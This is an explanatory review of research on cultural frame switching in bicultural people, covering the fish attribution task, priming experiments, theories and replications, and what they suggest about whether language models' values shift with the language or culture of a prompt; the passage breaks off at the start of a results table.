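# Cultural frame switching in bicultural people and what it suggests about values in language models

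## What bicultural frame switching is and why it is compared with language models

Cultural frame switching is a shift from interpreting a situation as people in one culture usually do to interpreting it as people in another do, when something in the surroundings brings that other culture to mind. Psychologists study it in people who have internalized two cultures. In *Multicultural Minds*, an article that much of the later work builds on, Hong, Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2000) quote a Mexican American who remembered being American at school, like everyone else there, and being Mexican again after going home in the afternoon.

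A child with only one culture could report a similar memory, since most children behave differently in front of teachers and grandparents. Psychologists wanted to know whether moving between cultural settings also changes how a bicultural person sees things, including things unrelated to school, family or nationality. Researchers have since asked a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models have learned from the writing of many cultures.

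### Bicultural people, frames and cues

A bicultural person is someone who has taken in the ideas, values and habits of two cultures. In *Multicultural Identity and Experiences*, Benet-Martínez (2016) includes immigrants and their children, long-term expatriates, international students, people of mixed ethnic background and people in intercultural relationships. She separates knowledge of a culture from attachment to it, since someone can know a culture thoroughly without feeling they belong to it. She also separates having two cultures from speaking two languages, although the two often go together. The second distinction matters for experiments that use a language to evoke a culture, because a fluent speaker may have learned the language in a classroom and picked up little of the culture.

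A cultural frame is the set of ideas and values, learned from one culture, through which a person interprets a situation. A cultural cue is anything that brings a culture to mind, such as a picture, a language, a place or a stated nationality. To test whether cues make people switch frames, psychologists mostly use priming, in which they show participants a cue and then measure its effect on a task they present as unrelated. In the best-known case, as Benet-Martínez recounts, Chinese-Western biculturals explained an ambiguous event in a more typically Asian way after seeing pictures of things like the Great Wall of China, and in a more typically Western way after seeing pictures of things like the White House.

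Psychologists call these explanations attributions. Suppose a colleague keeps arriving late. An observer who puts this down to laziness makes an internal attribution, which explains behaviour by the person's own character. An observer who blames unreliable trains or a manager who keeps everyone at work until midnight makes an external attribution, which explains behaviour by pressure from the group or the situation. Both can be reasonable, and often both are partly true. Cultural psychologists are interested in which one comes to mind first when the facts don't settle which is right.

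### The fish task

Most of the priming experiments on attribution use a drawing or short animation of one fish swimming ahead of a group, and ask the viewer to explain why it is in front. Saying that the fish is leading the others is an internal attribution, because it places the cause in the fish, while saying that the others are chasing it is an external attribution, because it places the cause in the group. The picture fits both explanations equally well, so the choice has to come from the viewer.

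The task goes back to the psychologists Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng. In *Culture and Cause* (1994), they reported that American students leaned towards internal causes for scenes of this kind and Chinese students towards external ones. The difference appeared only when the students could interpret what they saw as social behaviour. The two groups did not differ on physical events, which rules out the explanation that Chinese students prefer external causes for anything that moves. Morris and Peng attributed the difference to the theories of behaviour that people learn as they grow up. In an individualist culture, they argued, people learn to expect behaviour to come from character.

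They then looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. English-language newspapers attributed crimes more to the offender's character, while Chinese-language newspapers attributed the same crimes more to the offender's situation. Chinese and American survey respondents also differed in how they weighed personal and situational causes of recent murders, and in whether they thought a changed situation would have averted the killings. The newspaper result is the most interesting for the comparison with language models because it shows the cultural difference in printed text. A model trained on text from both cultures could pick up both habits of explanation.

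Researchers use fish instead of asking directly about individualism because a participant who has just looked at an American flag can guess the purpose of a question about how much she values independence. She may then play along, or recite what Americans are supposed to believe. Few people would suspect that a question about fish has anything to do with a flag, so if the answers still shift after the cue, it becomes more plausible that the cue changed how the participant saw the scene. The drawback is that the task is only distantly related to the beliefs and commitments that people usually mean when they talk about someone's culture.

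The contrast between East and West can also be overstated. In *Cultural Similarities and Differences*, Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett measured thinking about character and thinking about situations separately, and found that Koreans reasoned from character as much as Americans did. So a person who says that the group is chasing the fish may also be able to explain behavior by character. The fish task makes viewers choose between the two kinds of explanation, so it can't measure each one separately.

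### How large is a difference?

Studies of people and of models commonly report their results as an effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose that viewers rate from 1 to 10 how sure they are that the other fish are chasing the one in front. One group averages 6, the other averages 5, and the standard deviation in each is 2. Then

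*d* = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, but even with a large effect the two groups overlap a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 71 times in 100. With a *d* of 0.2, this happens about 56 times in 100, and with no difference between the groups it would happen 50 times. So a sentence such as "Chinese viewers see a chase" always describes averages.

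The value of *d* needs more careful reading with language models. For instance, in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran each task 100 times per condition on the same model. The standard deviation comes from variation in that one model's output, whereas in a study of people it comes mostly from differences between individuals. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a tiny standard deviation. If the standard deviation in the example above were 0.25, the same one-point gap would give a *d* of 4, which is enormous by the usual standard, although the answer would have moved no further along the scale.

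### How a language model learns

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes tokens as short chunks of text, such as common words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model contains a network of connections whose strengths, called weights, determine which token it predicts.

Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a passage of text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights so that the next attempt should be slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models train on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet over weeks or months. A model can learn cultural patterns this way without anyone writing them in by hand, because they help it predict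 text. For example, it will predict English-language crime reports better if it has learned that they tend to dwell on the killer's character, and Chinese-language reports better if it has learned that they have the opposite tendency.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but has no settled role. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They may train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts (supervised fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises outputs that they do not. Post-training adds a second set of standards, those of the developers and of the people whose preferences they collect, to whatever the model absorbed in pretraining.

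*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper presents evidence for this hypothesis from models' behaviour and inner workings. If it is right, the network can still produce the many cultural voices of its training text after post-training, which raises the question of what brings them out.

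The obvious candidate for a cultural prime in a language model is the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to respond to. To add a cultural cue, researchers can ask the same question in Chinese and in English, or open with a sentence stating that the person answering lives in China. This resembles priming in people, except that the cue and the task usually appear in the same text, so they are not presented as unrelated.

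### Merging or switching

Models are compared with bicultural people partly because some of their results look alike. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. Its answers were more interdependent in Chinese, that is, more centred on a person's ties to others, and more independent in English. Some researchers resist describing this as a bilingual person switching frames. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, replied that the tendencies are fragile. Hu and colleagues, including Kaiping Peng of the original fish study, reject treating a model as a stand-in for a bilingual person. They propose that its patterns are a distinct phenomenon, which they call machine culture.

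The underlying question, for both people and models, is whether a learner that has taken in several value systems merges them or keeps them apart and switches between them depending on context. A learner that merges them forms one mixed frame and uses it whichever culture is cued. If it keeps them apart, at least some of its values are context-cued, meaning that they guide its answers only when something in the context calls them up. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) proposed an early version of the second view for models, in which the values they express shift with the context. A learner may also merge in some respects and switch in others. Benet-Martínez points out that a person can regard her identity as a blend of two cultures and still alternate between them in how she acts.

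Developers have a practical interest in whether a change of language changes only a model's style or its values as well, which experiments can test. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character the company wants its models to have, allows Claude to adapt its tone to the setting but says its character and values should stay fundamentally the same. It compares this to the way people can adjust their style to their listener without becoming someone else.

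Such experiments are easy to over-interpret, because a changed answer does not always come from a changed value. A guest may take off her shoes in one house and keep them on in another out of the same respect for her hosts. Similarly, a model that gives different advice about a family quarrel in Tokyo and in Texas may be applying the same values to different circumstances, if what would help the family differs between the two places.

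A further difficulty is that the fish task measures attributions, which are interpretations of why something happened, while values concern what is worth wanting or how one ought to act. Someone can judge that the group is chasing the fish and think it a pity that groups behave like that, and two people who value independence equally can disagree about what the fish is doing. Evidence that attributions switch therefore doesn't show whether values switch. A person's attributions might also stay the same while her view of what she owes her parents changes from one setting to the other.

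Garcha, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing*, define a cultural frame as a system of learned ideas, knowledge, values and beliefs. Research on immigrants gives reason to doubt that when one part of the frame comes forward the rest comes with it, as this otherwise fair definition suggests. In her review, Benet-Martínez says that people can be bicultural in one domain and not in another. For example, someone might speak both languages fluently, keep to the heritage culture in family matters, and identify only as American. She also lists attributions and values as separate domains in which psychologists have reported frame switching.

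The same caution applies to the tests researchers give models. Four of the eight tasks that Hu and colleagues used concern cognitive style, such as whether a seagull belongs with the sky or with a dog, and the other four concern emotion. The researchers came closest to testing values when they asked which feelings the model would ideally like to have. A model could pair the seagull with the sky in one language and with the dog in another, yet give the same answer in both about whether it is right to lie for a friend.

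## Theories of how one mind holds two cultures

Whether a cue activates a whole culture or only a few pieces of it depends on how people hold cultures in mind. Morris, Chiu and Liu (2015), in *Polycultural Psychology*, quote textbooks that describe culture as a lens through which people see almost everything. If so, a bicultural person would need two lenses and a way to switch between them. In *Multicultural Minds*, Hong, Morris, Chiu and Benet-Martínez offered an alternative they call the dynamic constructivist account. In their view, a culture's influence comes and goes because people construct each interpretation from the ideas on their minds at the time.

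### From a cue to a judgment

The account starts from the claim that people store a culture as a loose network of specific ideas. Someone who grew up in Hong Kong may have learned that groups put pressure on their members, that one should not embarrass an elder, and that dragons bring luck. She associates these ideas because she learned them in the same surroundings, but they do not all follow from a master value such as collectivism. Research on differences within countries gives this some support. Morris and colleagues report that values vary more within countries than between them, and that different measures of how far people see themselves as independent of others do not correlate within a country. If everyone in a culture shared one general outlook, these measures should agree more. But poor questionnaires would also produce low correlations, so the finding is only suggestive.

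A network of this kind can contain contradictions. Many English speakers know both "many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth", and few feel a need to reconcile them, since they rarely think of both at once. Similarly, a bicultural person may have learned from one culture that people act from character and from the other that they act under social pressure. On the dynamic constructivist account, she can keep both ideas without discomfort because she uses only one at a time.

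A cue affects which culture a bicultural person draws on by changing which ideas are accessible. An idea is *available* if it is in a person's memory and *accessible* if it comes readily to mind. A picture of a dragon makes a Hong Kong student think of China, and then of other things she associates with China, including ideas about groups and individuals. Experiments by Zhang and co-workers, which Morris and colleagues describe, separate the two properties. Recent Chinese immigrants to the United States spoke English less fluently to a photograph of a Chinese face than to one of a white face, although they felt more at ease with the Chinese face. Their English was also less fluent after they saw pictures such as the Great Wall than after pictures such as Mount Rushmore. The immigrants knew the same amount of Chinese in both conditions, so the pictures changed only how readily it came to mind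 and interfered with their English.

Habit also makes ideas accessible. According to *Culture as situated cognition* (Oyserman, 2011), an idea that a person uses every day influences judgment in much the same way as one that a cue has just brought to mind, and the two effects add together. So a picture shown in an experiment competes with the ideas the participant uses in daily life.

An accessible idea guides judgment only if it is also applicable, meaning that it fits the task. The idea that groups put pressure on their members can help explain why one fish is swimming ahead of the others, but not why a stone sinks. A Chinese cue should therefore change how a bicultural person explains the fish but not how she explains the stone. Hong and colleagues later tested this prediction by varying the task. The requirement makes the account easier to refute. If cultural pictures shifted answers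 to every question, even those where the culture's ideas are irrelevant, a simpler explanation such as a change of mood or a wish to please the experimenter would look better.

Oyserman notes that some differences between Chinese and American participants appear only when people are under time pressure or have a strong need for a definite answer. This fits the dynamic constructivist account, since a hurried person is more likely to settle for the first applicable idea. It also limits what we can infer from a switch, because a cue may change someone's first thought about the fish without changing the conclusion she would reach after ten minutes of thought.

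### Does switching require two cultures?

The alternation model, an older theory that LaFromboise and colleagues proposed in 1993, likewise holds that a person can keep two cultures apart. They proposed it against the common assumption that members of a minority who enter the mainstream must gradually lose their original culture. As Garcha and colleagues summarise the model, a person can connect with both cultures without giving up her identity or valuing one over the other, and switching between them reduces stress and anxiety.

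The alternation model is mainly about social competence. It suggests that a bicultural person will learn to behave suitably in both settings and be better off for it. It gives no particular reason to expect that a picture of a dragon will change how she sees a fish, since that change doesn't help her fit in with anyone. The dynamic constructivist account predicts switching there too, because accessible ideas influence her whether or not the result is useful. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that people switch both automatically and deliberately, so each theory may describe part of what happens.

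It is less certain that frame switching benefits bicultural people than that they can do it. In *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* (2018), 127 bicultural people in the United States and Canada recalled feeling less authentic during an episode of frame switching than during episodes in the comparison conditions. In a second study, 97 mainstream Canadians read about a fictional bicultural man. They rated him as less authentic when he switched, and therefore as less likeable and trustworthy. The researchers chose Western settings because people there tend to expect others to behave consistently, so these effects may be smaller elsewhere. The first study also relied on memory, and people may feel authentic while switching and doubt this only afterward.

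Oyserman's theory, *culture as situated cognition*, departs further from the dynamic constructivist account, because in her view people do not need two cultures to switch. She argues that people everywhere acquire both an individualist and a collectivist mindset, because every society has to sustain the group, organise relationships and look after individuals' welfare. Each mindset includes knowledge, goals and ways of thinking. An individualist mindset inclines people to stand out and separate the main point from its context, while a collectivist mindset inclines them to fit in and look for connections. On this theory, Americans and Chinese differ, on average, largely in which mindset their surroundings usually make accessible.

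Oyserman illustrates this with the opening ceremony of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, where one girl appeared on stage while another sang out of sight. Early American reports raised concerns about the girls' self-esteem, since the organisers had in effect told each of them that she was not good enough. Early Chinese reports described two girls working together to represent their country well. She thinks these were the interpretations that came to mind first in each country, and that people in both countries could have reached either one.

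Oyserman's argument rests on the fact that a cue can bring an idea to mind only if the person already has it. In some studies, participants build sentences from scrambled words such as "similar" and "together". If Americans with no second culture then give more collectivist answers, they must already have had a collectivist mindset. Oyserman reports that experimenters can prime both individualist and collectivist mindsets in people from different societies.

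She also expects comparisons between countries to give inconsistent results, as they often do, because participants' answers depend on what is on their minds at the time. In *Priming “Culture”*, Oyserman and Lee (2007) describe a review of such comparisons in which Koreans scored as more collectivist than Americans only on scales that asked about relatedness to others. Japanese participants scored as *less* collectivist than Americans when the scales included items on group harmony and belonging. Norenzayan, Choi and Nisbett's finding that Koreans reason from character as much as Americans do also fits her expectation. But shifting mindsets may not have caused the irregular results. Oyserman and Lee's own examples suggest that the scales may have measured different things under one name.

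Situated cognition and the dynamic constructivist account make different but compatible predictions about which cues affect whom. Situated cognition predicts that words expressing a mindset will affect almost everyone. The word "together", for example, has a meaning related to collectivism, so it could influence anyone who understands it. The dynamic constructivist account predicts that pictures of a culture will affect only people who have internalised that culture. A dragon has no inherent link to collectivism, so it can affect a judgment about fish only in someone who has learned to associate dragons with a set of ideas about groups.

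The evidence on outsiders is more mixed than the first prediction suggests. Morris and colleagues cite one experiment in which subtle references to Chinese culture helped Asian Americans, but not people from outside Asian culture, process Asian material faster. In another, the yin-yang symbol led people who were not Asian to show some characteristically Asian biases. Morris and colleagues explain that a cue can affect insiders through their identity and outsiders through their stereotypes. A shift towards the cued culture is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that someone has internalised it, because they may only know how its members are supposed to think. The same doubt applies to a language model, whose training text contains stereotypes of a culture as well as writing by its members.

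Morris and colleagues' own framework, polycultural psychology, makes the line between bicultural people and everyone else less important. It holds that each person takes up some parts of her main culture and some parts of others, and that no two people have quite the same combination. Morris and colleagues compare cultural knowledge to a collection of apps, which people often pick up without noticing and which run only when something launches them. If it were like an operating system, they write, people would generally have to remove one culture before installing another.

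On the polycultural view, people should be able to pick up single foreign habits without becoming bicultural overall. Savani and co-workers had Indian and American participants work through many everyday decisions drawn from each other's culture, and the participants' own choices began to drift towards those typical of the other culture. This is hard to explain if people have to absorb a culture whole. However, almost any mixture of switching and blending would fit the polycultural framework, so it is less useful for predicting which mixture a particular person will show.

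Morris and colleagues also suggest that a cue may change a person's view of the local norm. In research they review, differences between countries in social judgment followed people's assumptions about what their society believes more closely than their personal values. Hong Kong biculturals explained behaviour in line with what they thought their audience believed, whether that audience was American or from Hong Kong. A person could do this without changing her own opinion. If most frame switching is of this kind, it is mainly evidence of what people know about norms and tells us little about whether they hold two sets of values.

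### When a person has to answer to both cultures

Frame-switching experiments usually cue one culture at a time. Tadmor and Tetlock (2006) object in *Biculturalism* that this design hides conflict between the cultures, since participants never have to deal with both at once. Many bicultural people do face both together, for instance when their parents and colleagues attend the same wedding.

Tadmor and Tetlock's model describes how someone becomes bicultural. A newcomer finds that her usual habits meet disapproval, starts to pay closer attention, and notices that people around her value different things. Her response depends on accountability, the need to justify oneself to people who matter. If she answers only to her compatriots, or only to her hosts, she can easily play down the other side's values. If she answers to both, each audience has good arguments that she can't dismiss. The conflict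 causes dissonance, the discomfort of holding incompatible commitments, and she has to work out a position that she can defend to everyone. An audience doesn't have to be present, because people also internalise the voices of those they feel close to.

Tadmor and Tetlock predict that people who go through this repeatedly will develop greater *integrative complexity*, the capacity and willingness to accept that competing views can both be legitimate and to draw connections between them. They give the example of a Chinese American caught between honesty and saving face. Suppose a relative has cooked a bad dinner and a colleague has written a bad report. She might decide to put tact first at home and honesty first at work, or she might find a gentle way to tell both of them the truth.

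Tadmor and Tetlock would count either solution as integration, since their definition includes both rules for when to use each worldview and ways of blending the two. In an experiment with cultural cues, however, only the person with the rule would change her answer between home and work. Switching therefore does not prove that someone has failed to reconcile her values. If she can explain why tact matters more at home, she may be applying one principle to different circumstances.

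Tadmor and Tetlock's model appears to conflict with the claim by Hong and colleagues that people can comfortably hold contradictory ideas. Tadmor and Tetlock reply that frame-switching research describes people who are already bicultural, while their model describes people who are still becoming bicultural. Perhaps people can hold two cultures comfortably only after they have resolved the conflicts between them. To test this, researchers would need to follow immigrants for years.

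Tadmor and Tetlock offer mostly indirect evidence. They cite a study of Yugoslavian children in Australia, in which children with friends from both groups became more bicultural over time than children with friends from only one. Mixed friendships could have made the children answerable to both groups, as the model requires. But children who were already comfortable with both cultures may have found it easier to make both kinds of friends. Tadmor and Tetlock accept a similar point about complexity, that people who already tolerate contradictions well may be the ones who become bicultural. They also expect integration to fail when the cultures are very different. People then tend to put off decisions, pass them to someone else or fall back on rigid responses.

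West, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, give blending a larger role. Their transformative theory covers hybridizing and integrating as well as frame switching. They object to models that treat a bicultural person as the sum of two cultural influences, and argue that mixing two cultures can produce something that neither contributed. If so, a person who blends two cultures may give answers that fall outside the range between those of people from each culture, not always within it as simple averaging would predict. A researcher who looked only for a midpoint would miss such answers.

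The theory also makes it less natural to sort people into types. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* draws on the same theory and suggests that bicultural people use several strategies to different degrees, and that most can probably use each to some extent. The terms "switcher" and "blender" best describe how someone responds to a given kind of question.

### Switching and blending in numbers

An illustration with made-up numbers shows what the two patterns would look like in an experiment. Suppose that a person using frame A gives an external explanation of the fish 30% of the time, and a person using frame B does so 70% of the time. A switcher has both frames and uses the cued one 80% of the time. Her share of external explanations is then

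under cue A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

under cue B: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%.

A blender has one mixed frame. If it lies exactly halfway, she gives external explanations 50% of the time under both cues.

The switcher's answers differ by 24 percentage points although the frames themselves are 40 points apart, because she sometimes uses the frame that the experimenter did not cue. If she uses the cued frame a fraction *u* of the time, the difference is

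(2*u* − 1) × 40 percentage points.

With *u* = 1, she switches perfectly and the difference is the full 40 points. With *u* = 0.5, the cue has no influence and the difference is zero, even though she has two separate frames. So if an experiment finds no effect, the participant may be a blender, or a switcher for whom the cue was too weak.

Without the cue, if the switcher uses each frame half the time, she gives external explanations 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50% of the time, the same as the blender. If the only possible answers are "internal" and "external" and she picks a frame independently each time, repeating the question does not distinguish the two people, because both sets of answers look like a series of fair coin tosses.

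A finer scale can distinguish the switcher from the blender. Suppose both rate from 1 to 10 how far the group caused the fish's behaviour. Frame A gives ratings around 3, frame B around 7, and the blender's mixed frame around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Both people still average 5, but the switcher's ratings form two clumps, with an overall standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, while the blender's form a single clump with a standard deviation of 1. The two clumps are better evidence of switching than the wide spread, since an erratic blender's ratings could also vary widely.

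Such data are hard to collect from people because they remember their earlier answers about the fish, so researchers mostly have to vary the cue. A language model can answer the same question many times with no record of its earlier answers, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

So far the switcher has moved towards the cued culture, which is an assimilative shift. In a contrastive shift she moves away from it. If she uses the *uncued* frame 80% of the time, the same frames give the opposite result:

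| Share of external explanations | Cue A | Cue B | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilative switcher | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| Contrastive switcher | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Blender | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A group with equal numbers of assimilative and contrastive switchers would average 50% under each cue. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the group blends, although nobody in it does. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to measure something beforehand that predicts which way each person will switch.

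The theories disagree about what causes contrastive shifts, in which people move away from the culture in a cue. In Oyserman's theory, people normally use whatever knowledge is accessible, but they may instead treat it as a standard to compare against. This could happen to anyone, whatever they feel about their cultures. Morris and colleagues attribute contrastive shifts to identity. Bicultural people who experience their cultures as conflicting may want to distance themselves from the culture in the cue, or to defend the one it leaves out. Tadmor and Tetlock suggest that these people may not have finished becoming bicultural, in which case their contrastive shifts should fade as they resolve the conflict.

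## Experiments that show bicultural people pictures of one culture

If the dynamic constructivist account is right, a few pictures of a culture should be enough to change how a bicultural person explains behaviour. Hong Kong was an obvious place to test this in the 1990s because most people there were Chinese, Britain had ruled the territory for more than 150 years, and English was a common language of education. The first experiments found the predicted shift, and many later researchers assumed without checking that the pictures worked. Two groups published checks in 2025. One found much larger shifts than the original experiments had, and the other found none in six attempts.

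### The original experiments

Hong, Chiu and Kung published the first results in 1997. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales later repeated the design and describe it in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (2025). In the main experiment, 303 Hong Kong students saw one of three sets of pictures. The Chinese and American sets each had eight icons, such as the Great Wall and a dragon for China, and Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty for America. The neutral set showed natural scenes such as clouds. The students then looked at a fish swimming ahead of a group and rated two explanations on a single 12-point scale. The high end meant they were confident that the fish was leading the others (an internal attribution), and the low end meant they were confident that the others were chasing it (an external attribution). In a separate experiment, 75 students explained the fish's behavior in their own words.

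| Pictures | Average rating (303 students) | Internal explanations in own words (75 students) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 7.22 | 84% |
| Neutral | 6.74 | 72% |
| Chinese | 6.28 | 52% |

The standard deviation of the ratings was about 2.5, so the difference between the American and Chinese pictures was

*d* = (7.22 − 6.28) / 2.5 ≈ 0.38.

With an effect of this size, a random student from the American group would give a more internal rating than a random student from the Chinese group about 61% of the time. The neutral group fell almost exactly halfway between the two, as expected if both sets of pictures moved people towards the culture shown.

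The effect on students' own explanations was larger, with a *d* of 0.72, but the sample was very small. If the 75 students were divided evenly into groups of 25, 21 gave internal explanations after American pictures and 13 after Chinese pictures. The gap is 32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly 8 to 56 points.

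The larger experiment is also weaker than it looks, because Hong, Chiu and Kung showed the pictures to whole classes on a screen. Everyone in a class saw the same set, so any other difference between the classes could be mistaken for an effect of the pictures. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the class size and *ρ* measures how much more alike classmates' answers are than those of other students. If classes had 30 students and *ρ* was 0.05, the divisor would be 2.45, and the 303 students would give only as much information as about 124 who took part separately. The difference of 0.38 would then be about 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about 2. These values are only an illustration, and the evidence would be stronger if classmates' answers were less alike.

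Hong and her co-workers extended the finding to human behaviour in *Multicultural Minds*. They asked 234 Hong Kong school pupils why a boy had broken his diet, and had them rate internal and external causes separately. Pupils gave more weight to outside pressure after seeing Chinese pictures than after American ones, but about the same weight to the boy's character. The fish experiment could not have shown this, because it used a single scale with leading at one end and being chased at the other. The result also fits the finding that Koreans reason from character as much as Americans do. It suggests that Chinese pictures may add an explanation without replacing the existing one.

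In another experiment from 1997, Hong Kong students who had seen Chinese icons endorsed Chinese values more strongly. This result would matter most for whether bicultural people's values depend on cues from their context, but the students could easily guess why someone was asking them about Chinese values, which is the problem the fish task was meant to avoid.

In 2003 Hong and co-workers tested whether an accessible idea affects judgment only when it is applicable, as their account requires. They showed Hong Kong students one of two versions of the fish picture. In one, the front fish had a different colour from the rest, so that it stood out as an individual against a group, while in the other all the fish had the same colour. American icons reduced external attributions, compared with Chinese and neutral pictures, only when the front fish stood out. This supports the account, since a general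 wish to please the experimenter should have affected answers to both versions. Defenders of the theory can also cite this result as a reason to set aside failed replications that use a picture in which the front fish blends in.

### Effects on values and on other outcomes

By the early 2000s, psychologists were using many cues besides pictures. *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Oyserman and Lee, pooled the results of 67 studies with 6,240 participants. Most of these studies cued individualism or collectivism without referring to a particular country. For example, participants circled either "I" or "we" throughout a story about a trip to the city, or spent two minutes thinking about either what they had in common with their family and friends or how they differed from them. Others read about a general who chose a warrior either for his talent or for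 his family ties.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Relating to others, such as feeling obliged to help | 13 | 0.61 |
| Ways of thinking, such as comparing or connecting things | 28 | 0.54 |
| Values | 15 | 0.29 |
| Descriptions of oneself | 21 | 0.26 |

Oyserman and Lee also found four studies of well-being, but a single study determined whether their average was positive or negative.

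The cues shifted values about half as much as they shifted ways of thinking. The effect on values was *d* = 0.29, which means that a random participant given the collectivist cue would express more collectivist values than a random participant given the individualist cue about 58 times in 100. The effect was 0.15 in the eleven studies with participants in Asia, compared with 0.50 in eight studies with Europeans and European Americans. Oyserman and Lee suspect that weaker cues explain much of this gap, since many of the Asian studies relied on a change of language. In studies that used standard questionnaires on individualism and collectivism, the effect was 0.39 in both regions. These questionnaires measure values more consistently, but their questions are also about the same thing that the cue has just brought up.

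The pooled effects are probably too large, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. Oyserman and Lee checked for this in two ways. They first calculated that it would take 3,495 unpublished studies with no effect to make the overall result non-significant. This makes it unlikely that the true effect is zero, but doesn't show how large it is. Their second check, trim-and-fill, gives a better idea of its size. If researchers publish everything, small studies should scatter evenly around the average, since chance makes some results too high and others too low. When the low ones are missing, the method adds imaginary studies to restore the balance. Oyserman and Lee had to add 24, which reduced the overall effect from 0.34 to 0.17.

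They did not repeat the correction for each outcome. If publication bias inflated the effects on all outcomes equally, the corrected effect on values would be about 0.15. Trim-and-fill can overcorrect, because small studies may also find larger effects by using stronger cues. Even so, the best estimate available in 2008 was that these cues shift expressed values slightly.

The 67 studies did not include the Hong Kong picture experiments. A supplement, *Priming Individualism and Collectivism*, lists two other studies with cultural icons, both by Briley and Wyer. Oyserman and Lee left these out of the main analysis because it was unclear what icons of a foreign country would cue. In one study, icons shifted values by 0.05 among 35 Americans and by 0.19 among 41 Hong Kong students. The supplement marks both results as unclear, and both samples are too small to distinguish such effects from zero.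 The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether pictures change values.

One of the best-known results in the meta-analysis has since failed to replicate. Gardner, Gabriel and Lee reported in 1999 that stories and pronouns about "I" or "we" changed how people described themselves, which values they endorsed and how strongly they felt people should help one another. In the conference poster *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions, value endorsement, or social obligation judgment*, Wu reports a preregistered replication with 468 participants in Shenzhen. Preregistration means researchers record their plan before they see the data, so they cannot choose the analysis that gives the best result.

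Wu tried to make the cues stronger than usual. Participants who read the story about the general, for example, also had to think of five more ways he could benefit his family, or himself. They then described themselves in writing, rated the importance of various values, and judged a woman who would not stop reading an exciting book to give her friend directions. The cues had no significant effect on any of these measures, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect. Time spent abroad made no difference either.

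Wu concludes that culture works through fixed habits and not through whatever ideas are accessible at the moment. That goes too far, since the failure of two cues doesn't show that every cue would fail. But the result is a problem for Oyserman's prediction that words expressing a mindset should influence almost everyone. It also casts doubt on the pooled effect on values, because the cues did not change participants' ratings of the kind of values researchers usually ask about.

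### Two papers with opposite results

The pictures appear to have worked better in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) than in any earlier study. The researchers tested 107 students in Hong Kong, 272 students in mainland China, and 258 mainland adults born before China began opening its economy in 1978. They expected no shift from the older group, who had grown up with much less exposure to Western culture. Few earlier studies had included such a group, which is needed to show that the pictures affect only people who know both cultures.

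Participants saw eight American, Chinese or neutral pictures online. They then looked at two cartoons, one with a fish in front of a group and one with a fish behind a group, and answered five questions about each on a 5-point scale. The researchers averaged the ten answers, and a higher score meant more internal attribution.

| Group | After American pictures | After neutral pictures | After Chinese pictures | American against Chinese (*d*) |
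|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong students | 3.24 | 3.07 | 2.70 | 1.48 |
| Mainland students | 3.33 | 3.20 | 2.96 | 1.06 |
| Older mainland adults | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.89 | 0.27 |

The shift among older adults was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.66, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the original Hong Kong effect. In a direct comparison, the pictures did affect the two mainland groups differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could be due to age instead of upbringing, since older people may respond less to such cues. However, the older adults described themselves as more changeable and contradictory after seeing Chinese pictures than after seeing neutral ones, which counts against that explanation because it shows that they did respond to some pictures.

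These self-descriptions also raise doubts about whether the students switched from one whole frame to another. Earlier research had found that East Asians tend to see themselves as more changeable and contradictory than Westerners do. If American pictures brought an American frame to mind, the students should have described themselves as less contradictory. Mainland students instead described themselves as more contradictory after American pictures than after Chinese ones (*d* = 0.42). Wang and colleagues suggest that American pictures remind Chinese students of the conflicting influences in their lives. That could be true, but the questionnaire was unreliable because its items did not agree well with one another. If the result is real, the pictures that made the students' attributions more American also made their self-descriptions less American.

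Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found no shift towards the culture in the pictures. They ran six experiments in Hong Kong between 2017 and 2022 and preregistered all of them, whereas Wang and colleagues did not preregister theirs. The first experiment used the original pictures, and the other five used a newer set with more cultural and fewer national symbols. In all six, participants also wrote about the culture in the pictures, then explained the fish in their own words before rating it on the 12-point scale. In the table below, positive numbers are shifts towards the culture in the pictures (assimilative), and negative numbers are shifts away from it (contrastive).

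| Experiment | Participants | Number | Shift in ratings (*d*) | Shift in own explanations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
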